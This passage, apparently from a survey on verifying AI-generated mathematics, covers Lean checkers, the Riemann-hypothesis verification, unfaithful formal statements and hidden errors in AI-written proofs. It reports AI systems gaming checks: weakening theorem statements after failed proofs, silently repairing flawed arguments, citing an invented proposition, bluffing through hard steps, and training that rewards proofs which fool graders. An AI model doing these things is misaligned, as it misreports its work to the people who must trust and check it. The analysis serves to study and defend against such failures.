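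A second checker helps most when the flaw is accidental and the two checkers fail for unrelated reasons. If each wrongly accepts one flawed proof in a thousand, both would accept an accidentally flawed proof about once in a million times. This calculation does not apply when a person or model searches for bugs on purpose, because a single proof can exploit a bug in each checker, as the Collatz disproof did. It also does not apply to checkers that share a design. Lean4lean, a checker by Mario Carneiro, had the same bug as the official kernel because Carneiro had copied that part of the kernel's method.

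More checkers make an attack harder, provided people test them. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public comparison of Lean checkers, runs each one on valid and invalid proofs. It ranks the checkers first by how few invalid proofs they accept, and only later by speed. By December 2026 it listed 36 checkers. The developers added the Collatz exploit to its tests, so anyone who writes a new checker will find out whether it has the same fault.

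A better defence is a checker that comes with a proof of its own correctness. On 30 July, two days after Gopinathan's report, Breitner began an experiment in which a checker would justify each of its steps in set theory. It worked on a sizeable part of Mathlib but was too slow to be practical. He then created con-leche, whose correctness needs only one general proof, done in advance. De Moura (2026) reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Claude wrote both the program and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has a counterpart in set theory, so con-leche cannot accept a contradiction unless set theory contains one. It checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds.

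Relying on con-leche is somewhat circular, because the official Lean kernel checked the proof that con-leche is correct. A kernel bug could in principle have let a faulty proof through, but only if a mistake in the proof happened to trigger the bug, and the known bugs took special programs to reach. The software that compiles con-leche's code into a running program is a more likely source of error. To guard against such errors, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, and then proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking method. A compiler bug that affects one version is unlikely to affect the other.

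All of these checkers follow the rules of Lean's logic, so they would all accept false theorems if the rules were inconsistent. Hales refers mathematicians to a 1997 paper by B. Werner, which showed how to translate between set theory and a close relative of Lean's logic. Work by Werner and Carneiro shows that Lean's logic is consistent exactly when ZFC is consistent with the added assumption that infinitely many inaccessible cardinals exist. These cardinals are infinite sizes so large that the usual operations of set theory cannot reach them from below. ZFC cannot prove that they exist (unless ZFC is inconsistent), but set theorists have studied them for about a century without finding a contradiction.

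Bresolin and Mamino (2026) prove a closer connection in *Reflections on Trusting Lean*. They show that Lean can prove a statement about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers exactly when this enlarged set theory can. Mathematicians can put the Riemann hypothesis in that form, so a Lean proof of it would show that the enlarged set theory can prove it too, which is nearly the standard that mathematicians already use.

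### Checking the Riemann hypothesis

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis was the hardest test of this machinery. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released it on 20 November 2026 as 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, or modules. It contains five main theorems, including the Riemann hypothesis and its generalization to Dirichlet L-functions, which are relatives of the zeta function. There was no paper to referee, and according to Torres, Alpöge explained that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

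Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology compiled the code and posted results throughout the day. By 22:05 UTC, he had reported the following in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026).

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Compile all the modules | No errors in 175,187 |
| List the axioms | Only the three standard ones |
| Compare the Mathlib files with the official copies | All 8,322 identical, byte for byte |
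| Replay the compiled modules through Lean's kernel | Accepted all 175,187 |
| Run nanoda on the exported proof | Accepted in about 28 minutes, on 80 processor threads |
| Run con-leche on the exported proof | Accepted in 3 minutes 15 seconds, on 64 threads |
| Run lean4lean on the compiled modules | Accepted all 175,187, five of them after Sutherland raised a limit on the number of steps |
| Compare the five statements with a trusted challenge, using con-leche | All five match |

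The comparison of Mathlib files matters because Mathlib contains the definition of the Riemann hypothesis, and somebody who altered that definition, or anything it depends on, could make the theorem easy to prove. The list of axioms matters because Sutherland compiled the code with Lean 4.33.1, which still had the bug that Trail of Bits used for its fake proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. That trick always leaves an extra axiom in the list, and there was none here.

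The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean 4.36.0 declined to check the proof because it contains a kind of inductive type that they did not support. This did not mean that they had rejected the proof, and a newer version of con-leche accepted it. Lean's own kernels, which can use only one processor thread, were still checking the exported file when Sutherland posted the table's results.

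The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. It goes through Buzzard's four questions in turn. Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same exported file. Comparator and con-leche had each confirmed that the theorem proved was the one stated in Mathlib. The official kernel, con-leche, con-ron and several other checkers had all accepted the exported proof. These last checks ran on inert data, so a malicious program in Alpöge's files could not affect them.

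Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, ran separate checks on the university's servers, starting from Alpöge's original archive. Rubinstein (2026) reports the results as of 21 November in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. All 175,187 modules compiled, the theorems used only the three standard axioms, and Lean's kernel accepted every module on replay. Nanoda checked the 1,484,729 definitions and theorems behind the five results and found no errors. Rubinstein also searched all the source files for anything that might introduce an unproved assumption, and published the scripts and a log of the problems encountered.

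Sutherland and Rubinstein used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to run their checks. Claude therefore helped find the proof, write con-leche and run the tests. A sceptic could reasonably want evidence that does not depend on Claude. Bailey and Carneiro developed nanoda and lean4lean independently, and both programs accepted the proof. Sutherland also published the exported file with its checksum, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Anyone with about 100 gigabytes of memory can download the file, confirm that it is the same one and run a checker without any AI.

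After these checks, the theorem could be false only if Mathlib's statement is wrong in a way that the experts missed, the same false proof passed several separately written checkers, or the set theory behind the checkers is inconsistent. All three are unlikely. The checks don't help anyone understand why the theorem is true, and mathematicians have begun working on that separately.

The size of the proof remains a problem for anyone who wants to repeat the checks, because its export takes up 61.6 gigabytes. At the same rate, a billion lines of Lean would need about 3.6 terabytes, far more than the memory of an ordinary computer. De Moura reports that people are already proposing libraries of that size, and that a collection of code for a general form of the Courtade–Kumar conjecture exceeds 50 million lines. He acknowledges that the current way of using external checkers will not scale to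 such projects. His team is working on more compact export files and on letting external checkers test only what has changed.

Shorter proofs would help too. On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a rewritten version of the Riemann proof with the same five theorem statements. A readable edition has about 300,000 lines and a compact one about 76,000, which is less than half a percent of the original. Rubinstein compiled the compact edition's 794 modules and ran Comparator in paranoid mode. After five hours, all six kernels had accepted it, including the bundled con-leche and con-ron. Rubinstein could not use the usual sandbox on the Waterloo computers, but Sutherland ran the same test inside one and got the same result.

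## Whether the formal theorem is the theorem in the paper

Running six kernels on a proof instead of one gives no extra evidence that the formal statement has the right meaning. Someone has to read the statement, and even a single line can mislead. On the blog Xena, Buzzard gives one that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

```
∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

In words, the statement is that aⁿ + bⁿ does not equal cⁿ for any natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still compiles it, because a false statement can be well formed.

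This mistake would do little harm. Nobody can prove a false statement in Lean without exploiting a bug, so anyone who tried would notice the missing condition that a, b and c are positive. Mistakes that make a statement easier to prove are more dangerous. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates both kinds with the extreme value theorem, which states that every continuous function f on a compact set K (for real numbers, a closed and bounded set) attains its maximum.

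| Formal version | What it amounts to |
|---|---|
| If K is compact and not empty, some x in K has f(y) ≤ f(x) for every y in K | The theorem |
| The same, without "not empty" | False, because an empty set contains no x |
| If K is compact, then for every y in K some x in K has f(y) ≤ f(x) | True of any function at all, since x can be y |

Lean would accept a one-line proof of the third version, and a hurried reader could take it for the theorem.

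Other errors come from Lean's conventions. Every function in Lean must return a value for every input, so Mathlib supplies a default value where a textbook would call the result undefined. For example, if a matrix has no inverse, Mathlib sets its inverse to the zero matrix. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI translation that became false for this reason. The textbook claim was that any nonempty set of n × n matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. In the Lean version, the set containing only the zero matrix meets these conditions but does not contain the identity. Three human reviewers scored this translation 10, 5 and 2 out of 10, so experts can miss such a problem or disagree about how much it matters.

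### Statements that rest on thousands of lines

Most famous theorems take only a few lines to state in Lean if Mathlib already contains the concepts they use. When it doesn't, someone has to define them first, and a mistake in any definition can change the theorem. For example, Buzzard reported in November 2026 that a proposed formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, relied on more than 10,000 lines of new code.

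The classification of finite simple groups is a harder case. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, much as primes are the building blocks of whole numbers. The theorem lists them all, as several infinite families and 26 exceptions called the sporadic groups. A company, Axiom, has announced a formal proof of it, which is part of Tau Ceti, a library of Lean code written by AI. The file that states the theorem imports over 250,000 lines, and about 5,600 of them contain the definitions that determine what the theorem means. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups carefully.

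He considers the proof itself the strongest evidence that the statement is right. If the code defined one of the sporadic groups wrongly, the real group would be missing from the list, the formal theorem would be false, and Axiom's system could not have proved it. That is a good argument, but it only rules out mistakes that make the theorem false. A mistake that made one of the families too broad would make the theorem easier to prove, and a successful proof would not reveal it. A person still has to read the 5,600 lines, or at least test them by proving known facts about the groups they define.

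### Code for a different theorem

In OpenAI's October release, 290 results came with Lean code. Buzzard reports that for about 38 of them, or 13 percent, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a question in commutative algebra that had been open since 1960. The main theorem in the code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper, which Buzzard calls an impressive achievement, but it is not the conjecture. The file is in a folder of challenge files for Comparator, so a pass from Comparator would confirm the corollary without checking the conjecture.

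OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main theorem. Buzzard's impression is that the company published with some of the formalizations incomplete. A Mastodon user, theHigherGeometer (2026), believes that the code accompanying a paper on the homotopy hypothesis is also incomplete. Besides the missing theorems, many of the release's written and formal versions "diverge in subtle or significant ways", according to *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026).

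### How often translations go wrong

Zhang and colleagues measured how often AI translations of mathematical statements into Lean compile but are unfaithful to the original. They had AI systems translate 227 statements from four university textbooks, without proofs. An agent based on GPT-5.2, an older OpenAI model, produced code that compiled for 87.2 percent of the statements, but two AI judges accepted its translations as faithful for only 57.7 percent of the 227. Human reviewers checked all 67 translations that compiled but that the judges rejected, and confirmed that 54 were wrong.

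Lean's error messages were partly responsible, because a model that keeps rewriting a translation until it compiles can change what the statement means. Without tools, GPT-5.2 produced 54 translations that compiled, and the judges rejected 9 of them. When it could read Lean's error messages and try again, 203 compiled and the judges rejected 76. The messages still helped overall, since the number of accepted translations rose from 45 to 127.

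Newer models do much better. With no tools, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 wrote translations that compiled for 94.3 and 96.0 percent of the statements. A single AI judge rejected 54 of their translations, but a closer review attributed only 4 of these rejections to translation errors. One of the four involved a textbook problem that counts the commutative groups with n elements. Because of a Lean default, the code compares the groups through the same built-in operation, so they all look alike and the count is always 1, even though it should be 2 for n = 4.

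These figures probably overstate the new models' performance a little. Nobody reviewed the translations that the judge accepted, and the textbooks are public, so the new models may have seen them in training. AI models did the closer review, and they had missed about one error in six in an earlier comparison with human labels.

Research papers are harder to translate than textbook statements because they rely on context from earlier pages. *Paper2Lean* (Bai, Li et al., 2026) used GPT-5.6 Terra to translate 20 optimization papers into Lean. Every project compiled without a `sorry`. Four experts then compared the formal statements with the papers and judged 473 of 494 (95.7 percent) faithful. (The paper-by-paper figures instead add up to 24 unfaithful statements among 497.) Seven of the 20 papers had at least one unfaithful statement.

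In one of the failures, a remark in the original paper claims that a point moving over time converges in a strong sense if the Kadec–Klee property holds. The Lean version leaves out the moving point, assumes the Kadec–Klee property, and concludes that same property. Its proof is `id`, the function that returns its input unchanged. An AI checker had approved this translation.

The system could also add an assumption to a theorem after repeatedly failing to find a proof. Sometimes the assumption was a condition that the paper had left implicit. In another case, the system assumed key facts that the paper proves.

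An earlier and larger project went much worse. In spring 2026 Meta announced that it had translated 26 textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean. *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) quotes several Lean users who looked at the results. One of them, Jack McCarthy, could not find any accurate statements in a book that Meta said was 56 percent formalized. AI systems had done most of the checking for faithfulness. The users commented on individual books and did not audit the project systematically, but they did not need subtle tests to find the errors.

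### A correct Lean proof of a wrong argument

All these failures concern statement fidelity. Even with a perfectly faithful statement, the argument in the paper may still be wrong. Bastounis and colleagues demonstrate this with a school exercise. Let

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1.

The theorem is that p(x) ≥ 0 whenever x ≥ −1, which is true. They wrote a deliberately bad proof, which says that p has a double root at −1 and a single root at 1, so that

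p(x) = (x − 1)(x + 1)²,

and that both factors are non-negative. At x = 0 this product is −1, but p(0) = 1, so the factorization is wrong. The first factor is also negative whenever x is below 1. The correct factorization is (x − 1)²(x + 1), which does prove the theorem.

They asked ChatGPT, running GPT-6 Astra, to write their argument as a Lean proof. It returned a proof with the correct factorization, and Lean accepted it. Lean's acceptance of that proof does not confirm the written one.

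Correct arguments can change too. A second example is the theorem that tr(A²) ≥ 0 for a real symmetric matrix A, where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. The written proof first changes coordinates so that A becomes diagonal. ChatGPT's version skips this step and shows directly that tr(A²) is the sum of the squares of all the entries of A. The new proof is shorter and arguably better, but it leaves the written proof's change of coordinates unchecked.

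An AI system that formalizes a proof usually revises its code until Lean accepts it, and Lean checks only whether the code proves the formal statement. If the written argument is wrong, no faithful translation of it can pass, so the system can succeed only by finding a different proof.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4* (Gui, Yang and Shi, 2026) tested seven models by changing the text of proofs. For example, if a proof went from 2x + 3 = 17 to 2x = 14, an edit might change the 14 to 16. A faithful translation would contain 2x = 16, and Lean would then expose the error. The 2,637 edits changed numbers, reversed symbols or deleted the reason for a step. The models mostly restored the original. Four of the seven were small models trained to find proofs, so the test may overstate the problem for today's best systems, though the ChatGPT example shows that those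 systems can also make silent repairs. This is a serious drawback for a referee who wants to know whether the submitted proof contains a mistake, even if it helps someone who wants the theorem proved.

### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper and its Lean code

According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), GPT-6 Astra spent 17 hours formalizing and verifying the Navier–Stokes result after other agents had found it. In its repository, OpenAI describes the code as a formalization of the paper's results. Bastounis and colleagues compared two steps of the paper with the closest code they could find, and in both cases the code proves something different.

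The first step, in Lemma 8.6, is about functions F on a torus, which is a square with its opposite edges joined. An operator N takes the derivative of a function in one fixed direction, and N⁻¹ undoes this. Write ‖G‖ᵣ for the largest size that G or any of its derivatives up to order r reaches. The two bounds are:

- in the paper, ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ C ‖F‖ₘ₊₄;
- in the code, ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ K ‖F‖ₘ₊₅.

The constants C and K can depend on m but not on F. The theorem in the code assumes control of one more derivative of F and reaches the same conclusion, so it is weaker.

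The difference comes from how the two proofs add up an infinite series. Both break F into waves, each with a frequency k. Undoing N can enlarge a wave by a factor of roughly |k|, and taking m derivatives enlarges it by another |k|ᵐ. If m + 4 derivatives of F are bounded, the wave is at first no larger than about |k|⁻⁽ᵐ⁺⁴⁾, so after both steps it is no larger than about |k|⁻³. In two dimensions, the number of frequencies of size about r grows in proportion to r, so the total behaves like the sum of r × r⁻³ = r⁻², which is finite. The Lean proof needs the extra derivative because it reuses a general lemma that requires |k|⁻⁴.

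The Lean proof still reaches the final theorem with the weaker bound, because the functions in the lemma have derivatives of every order. But the code does not support the paper's bound with m + 4.

The second difference is more substantial. The paper's proof that two solutions must be the same includes a bound on the contribution of the pressure. This bound depends only on the size of the difference between the two velocities. The Lean bound also depends on how steeply that difference varies, which makes the two bounds hard to compare. The paper cites a known theorem about an operator called the Riesz transform, while the Lean proof uses a simpler fact about the same operator and ends up with the extra term.

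Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the paper is wrong. They examined only two steps, because comparing even one by hand is slow and delicate. When they asked ChatGPT about each step, it described the mismatch in a little over three minutes. The kind of model that introduces mismatches may therefore also be a good tool for finding them, if a person confirms what it reports.

### A problem harder than the halting problem

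Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no automatic translator can be faithful on every text. Their theorem builds on the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given computer program will ever stop. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can decide this for all programs.

Imagine a textbook that lists polynomials with whole-number coefficients. For one of them, p, the author defines n₀ as the smallest natural number n for which the equation

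p(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0

has no solution in natural numbers x₁, …, xₖ. The author then sets r = 1/(n₀ + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The algebra is trivial, but the remark makes sense only if n₀ exists.

Suppose p is x₁ + x₂ − n. Then every n has a solution, x₁ = n and x₂ = 0, so n₀ does not exist and r is undefined. But Mathlib's function for the smallest element of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. A translation that uses this function sets n₀ = 0 and r = 1, and Lean accepts the proof even though r is undefined in the original statement.

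The problem with this p is easy to see, but for other polynomials it may be impossible to detect. Showing that a single value of n has no solution requires ruling out infinitely many candidates, which is in general as hard as the halting problem. Finding out whether any such n exists may require settling whether a solution exists for each of infinitely many values of n. Bastounis and colleagues prove that with nine or more unknowns, no algorithm can always decide whether n₀ exists, even with an imaginary device that solves the halting problem. More elaborate definitions make the problem harder still, without limit. Therefore, no translator can always give either a faithful translation or a correct report that none is possible.

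This is a worst-case result, so we can't infer from it how often a translator will fail on the texts that mathematicians actually write. A related theorem shows that no algorithm can decide which mathematical statements have proofs, yet people and AI systems prove new ones all the time. Authors normally show that an object exists before they use it, and a referee would send back a paper that lacked this step. A careful translator could likewise make the existence of n₀ a separate lemma and leave a `sorry` if it found no proof. The theorem also doesn't give people an advantage over AI, since people have no general method for such questions either.

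Bastounis and colleagues therefore exaggerate when they call current methods "doomed to mistranslate". The error rates that Zhang, Bai and their colleagues measured are a better guide to the risk of mistranslation in an ordinary paper. The example does show that a default value can hide the fact that nobody has shown an object to exist, and reviewers can check for this.

### What a faithful statement settles

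One reply to much of this criticism is that a checked proof of a faithful formal statement establishes that the theorem is true, whatever is wrong with the paper, as Flyspeck did for the Kepler conjecture. Avigad and colleagues wrote in October that there seemed to be little doubt about OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result, even though they found the written proof mostly incomprehensible. Bastounis and colleagues also agree that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, and object only to treating the paper as verified.

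The reply is right about the theorem, and it greatly reduces how much someone has to read. A person who only wants to know whether solutions can break down needs to check the final formal statement and its definitions. The difference between m + 4 and m + 5 doesn't matter for that purpose.

A mismatch between the paper and the Lean code matters to anyone who uses the paper for other work. A mathematician who cites the bound with m + 4 relies on a claim that the Lean code does not prove. Someone who wants to apply the method to another equation has to trust the written steps or extract the method from the Lean code. A journal that publishes the paper vouches for the text. Avigad and colleagues add that the correctness of a result like Fermat's Last Theorem was never seriously in doubt, so a formal proof is valuable mainly for what people can learn from it and build on it.

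### Ways to check the match

The simplest precaution is a trusted statement file, like the challenge file that Comparator uses. In *Updates*, the blogger gasstationmanager (2026) offers a template that keeps all of a project's statements in one folder and checks the proofs against them with Comparator and a similar tool, SafeVerify. The research group Epoch AI takes a similar approach to 68 open problems. It took 50 formal statements from Google's Formal Conjectures project and had AI write the other 18. It warns that its staff are not Lean experts and is looking for more reviewers. This precaution works best when the system that writes the proof cannot edit the statement, because it may otherwise make the theorem easier, as the system in *Paper2Lean* sometimes did after failing to prove one.

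The trusted file also has to be short enough to read. Lean runs a public leaderboard for AI formalization and asks for problems that mostly use existing Mathlib definitions and add perhaps a page of new ones. A specialist can check a page in an afternoon. The classification of finite simple groups needs too many new definitions to check that quickly.

People who cannot read Lean can ask for a literal translation of the code back into English. The translation must be literal because a model given the name "FermatsLastTheorem" may state the famous theorem instead of translating the code. A literal version of Buzzard's example would begin "for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, including 0", which would make the mistake visible. Bastounis and colleagues point out that this second translation can also be unfaithful. A match with the paper is therefore only weak evidence that the two theorems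 are the same, though a mismatch is worth investigating.

AI judges can compare the formal theorem with the one in the paper. Zhang and colleagues combined a compilation check with two judges and found that, on a random sample, the result agreed with the majority of human reviewers in 91.5 percent of cases. Pairs of human reviewers agreed with each other in 76 to 91 percent. But as translations improve, a larger share of a judge's flags will be false alarms. Suppose a judge is wrong about one in ten faithful translations and one in ten unfaithful ones. If 300 of 1,000 translations are unfaithful, it flags 270 of them along with 70 faithful ones, so 79 percent of its flags are correct. If only 10 are unfaithful, it misses one and flags the other 9 along with 99 faithful ones, so only 8 percent of its flags are correct.

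A judge should reject a formal statement that has a fatal flaw, whatever its other scores. *FaithSieve* (2026), which checks written proofs one step at a time, uses an AI checker to score several aspects of each formal statement, but automatically fails any that states the converse of the step or assumes what the step is meant to prove. Such a rule should have stopped the Kadec–Klee translation, provided the checker detected the repetition.

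Another test is to change one hypothesis at a time and run the proof again. In the third version of the extreme value theorem, the proof still works without the word "compact". The real theorem needs compactness, so the formal statement must be wrong. This test helps a reader decide where to look, but it can mislead. Sometimes a paper includes a hypothesis it doesn't need, and sometimes a proof breaks although the changed statement is still true.

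Problems with a single numerical answer allow a more conclusive check. If Lean accepts one proof that the answer is 5 and another that it is 7, the formal statement does not capture the problem. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) used this method to flag 225 statements, about 6 percent of its total. Programs can also search for contradictory hypotheses and counterexamples. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) describes such tools but concludes that finding many defects still requires someone to understand what the statement means.

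### A fidelity audit

*Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026) combines several of these checks in one procedure, developed partly from the examples of Bastounis and colleagues. The paper distinguishes the claim, which is what the author wrote, from the artefact, which is the code that runs. For statement fidelity, the two must have the same objects, hypotheses, order of "for every" and "there is", and conclusion, including any numbers in it. Every object the claim mentions must also exist, which covers the case of n₀. Argument fidelity also requires the code to follow the author's argument.

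The audit starts from the author's exact words, which nobody may change once the checks begin. An auditor, who can be an AI, goes through nine steps. The main ones are to:

1. extract the claims from the paper again and work out which code checks each of them, without seeing the reasoning of whoever wrote the code;
2. look for placeholders, extra axioms and default values;
3. translate the code literally back into words;
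4. change one hypothesis or constant at a time and rerun the check;
5. log every mismatch and propose a verdict for each claim.

There are five possible verdicts. The examples in the table are cases from this section, not ones that Eigner and colleagues classified.

| Verdict | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Statement changed | The code establishes something else | The code for Lech's conjecture, which proves Corollary 5.4 |
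| Undecided | Nobody can yet say whether the two match | The textbook remark about r, when it is unknown whether n₀ exists |
| Not proven | A faithful attempt failed | The wrong factorization, translated as written |
| Proof changed | The claim holds, but by another argument | ChatGPT's version of the same exercise |
| Faithful | The checks found no difference | The extreme value theorem with "not empty" included |

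If more than one verdict applies to a claim, the claim gets whichever is listed first. Separate verdicts for each claim suit a paper like OpenAI's, because a single label would mislead readers about either the m + 4 bound or the main theorem. The bound would count as "statement changed", and the main theorem would count as "proof changed" if its formal statement is faithful.

People make decisions at four points. Before the run, they state the claims and any interpretation that must not be left to the software. After the run, they review how the software interpreted ambiguous wording. After the audit, they decide how to handle each mismatch. They can try again, label the difference, revise the claim, or give up. At the end, they accept or reject the verdicts and decide what to change in the paper.

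Eigner and colleagues tried the first part of the procedure on the claim that the largest value of xe⁻ˣ for x ≥ 0 is 0.37. The exact maximum is 1/e, or about 0.3679. Their software identified that 0.37 could be exact or rounded, and tested both readings. Lean proofs showed that the exact reading is false and that the rounded one, which puts the maximum between 0.365 and 0.375, is true. Only the author can say which reading was intended.

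They did not run the audit itself on this example, and they have not measured how many mismatches it finds or how long it takes. In their current version, one AI writes the formal statements, the back-translations and the audit, so it could misread a claim the same way in all three. They suggest repeating a sample of the audits with a different model or a person, and testing the procedure on claims whose correct verdict is already known. The translations that Zhang and colleagues' reviewers labelled are public and would be a good first test set.

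## How errors hide in written AI proofs, and how common they are

About 45 percent of the 722 papers in OpenAI's October release came with some Lean code, according to Buzzard's post on Xena. The others exist only as text, so readers have to find any errors themselves. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to part of the release, quotes OpenAI's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues."

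The best record of such issues comes from First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on research problems whose solutions mathematicians have kept offline. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports the referees' findings on 39 AI-written solutions, and most of the real examples below come from it.

### Five kinds of error

A proof can cite a real theorem in a case it does not cover. Let fₙ(x) equal n when x is between 0 and 1/n, and 0 everywhere else. The area under each fₙ is n × 1/n = 1. At any fixed x above 0, fₙ(x) becomes 0 once n is large enough, so the limit is 0 and has no area under it. A careless author could write "the areas converge to the area under the limit, by the dominated convergence theorem" and conclude that 1 = 0. The theorem requires a single function with finite area that lies above every fₙ. No such function exists here, because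 a function above every fₙ must be at least roughly as large as 1/x near 0, and the area under 1/x there is infinite.

Momus, a Princeton system, made this kind of mistake on a problem adapted from Richard Schwartz's theorem about paper Möbius bands. It applied the theorem directly, even though the maps in the problem stretch and the theorem is about paper, which does not. Extending the result to such maps was essentially the task.

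Sometimes the reference contains only a weaker claim, or does not contain the claim at all. A theorem of Lebesgue states that an increasing function has a slope at almost every point, meaning that the exceptions have total length zero. A proof that cites it for *every* point is wrong, because the function that equals x below 0 and 2x from 0 onward has a corner at 0, and so no slope there. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro made the same slip, from "almost everywhere" to "everywhere", on a problem about a randomly disturbed heat equation. Its solution had identified this as the key point, and the editors thought that a non-expert would find the error hard to isolate. On a geometry problem contributed by Larry Guth, the model cited a numbered proposition from one of Guth's earlier papers, but the paper contains no such statement. The invented proposition was essentially the theorem to be proved, so the rest of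 the proof was easy.

Slips in signs and quantifiers are hard to see because the right and wrong versions look similar. If a ≤ b, then c − a ≥ c − b, and an author who forgets to reverse the sign gets a lower bound on c − b instead of an upper one. Quantifiers are phrases such as "for every" and "there is", and their order matters. For every x between 0 and 1 there is an n that makes xⁿ smaller than 0.01, such as n = 44 for x = 0.9 and n = 459 for x = 0.99. But no single n works for every x, since x can always be closer to 1. A quick test can catch some of these slips. Momus began its answer to Guth's problem with two inequalities between measurements of two boxes. A referee noticed that enlarging both boxes by a factor k multiplies one side by k⁴ and the other by k⁵, so the inequalities cannot hold for boxes of every size.

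An author can also describe a hard step as routine. Fermat's Last Theorem only needs to be proved for exponent 4 and the odd primes, because a solution for exponent 15, say, would give one for exponent 3, since a¹⁵ = (a⁵)³. Someone could explain this reduction over a full page and then add that the prime exponents follow "by standard arguments". Nothing on the page would be false, but the proof would be missing the part that took mathematicians more than 350 years. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro did something similar on a problem about matroids, which generalize linear independence. It explained the easy material at length and then covered the crucial step in one vague paragraph, citing important works that had nothing to do with the claim.

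Finally, a proof can treat a special case as if it were general. The identity (A + B)² = A² + 2AB + B² holds for numbers but can fail for matrices, because AB and BA can differ. Suppose A and B are 2 × 2 matrices with zeros everywhere except for a 1 in the top right corner of A and a 1 in the bottom left corner of B. Then (A + B)² is the identity matrix, but the formula gives a matrix with a 2 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere. On the matroid problem, a system called ProofCouncil supported its central claim with two citations, but one proved only a special case and the other was irrelevant. The referees thought the claim was probably true, but it was not in the literature, and they agreed that proving it would take substantial work.

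*LeanPRM* (2026) assembled 4,264 incorrect proofs for research on automatic checking. Its classification of errors also includes missing cases, faulty algebra and constructions that lack the property the proof needs. Sometimes every step of a proof is correct, but it proves the wrong theorem. On Guth's problem, a system from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) proved a weaker statement than the one it had been given.

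### Why a reader misses them

People make all these mistakes too, but they usually leave clues. Tao describes the "natural friction" in a human proof, such as an apologetic remark, an unusually careful lemma, or a paragraph that the author has obviously rewritten several times. These clues show readers where the author struggled, and so where to read more carefully. A language model can remove them all and present the hardest step in the same tone as the easiest.

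The First Proof referees found that the solutions often covered routine parts in meticulous detail and difficult ones only briefly. One solution explained that (d − 1) − b = d − b − 1. A reader who has checked several such pages and found every line correct has little reason to suspect the next line when it cites a standard argument.

Bad writing can hide a gap as well as polished writing can. Referees also complained of undefined words, unexplained notation and arguments so tangled that they were hard to check line by line, even in solutions that turned out to be correct. The Harvard Mathematics Department recalls that some AI solutions to First Proof's first batch were "nearly impossible to vet for correctness".

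Training may make hidden errors more likely. Tao argues that generative AI optimizes for output that looks satisfactory, which is not the same as output that is satisfactory. Suppose, for example, that a model in training gets one point when a grader accepts its proof and nothing otherwise, and that the grader accepts one flawed proof in five. On a problem the model cannot solve, admitting failure scores 0, while a plausible but flawed proof scores 0.2 on average, so training favours the flawed proof. A stricter grader would lower that average, but the flawed proofs it still accepted would be the ones with the best-hidden errors.

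First Proof's organizers changed these incentives for their third batch. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in mathematics, reports that wrong solutions could receive negative scores, while a blank or openly partial answer scored zero. If a wrong proof loses a full point when the grader catches it, the bluff in the example above scores 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average. This scoring gives developers a reason to build systems that can decline to answer, though it does not change how the underlying models were trained.

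The instructions to the model may also matter. OpenAI's prompt for the second batch told ChatGPT 5.5 Pro to "not return until a complete proof is achieved". The model failed on five problems, and the editors' summaries describe none of those solutions as openly partial. ProofCouncil and the UCLA system, which relied mainly on the same model but used it differently, each reported once that they had not solved the problem. These numbers are too small to prove anything about the prompt, but the instruction seems poorly suited to finding out when a model has no proof.

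### What the referees found in First Proof

Each of the ten problems in the second batch had an unpublished proof of at most eight pages. The organizers ran the AI systems themselves, with a 24-hour limit and no human help. Thirty experts graded the solutions, two or three to each, without knowing which system had written them. The editors used these referees' reports to give each solution one of four verdicts: essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions or reject. The first two counted as passes. A solution with a mathematical gap could still pass if the referee would trust a specialist to fix the gap and would not need to check the correction.

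Three of the four systems were harnesses, programs that call a model many times and have it check its own work. The table shows the editors' verdict counts for each system.

| System | Main model | Passed | Major revisions | Rejected | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 of 9 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| UCLA Moonshot Harness | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 of 10 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 of 10 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
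| Momus | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 of 10 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 |

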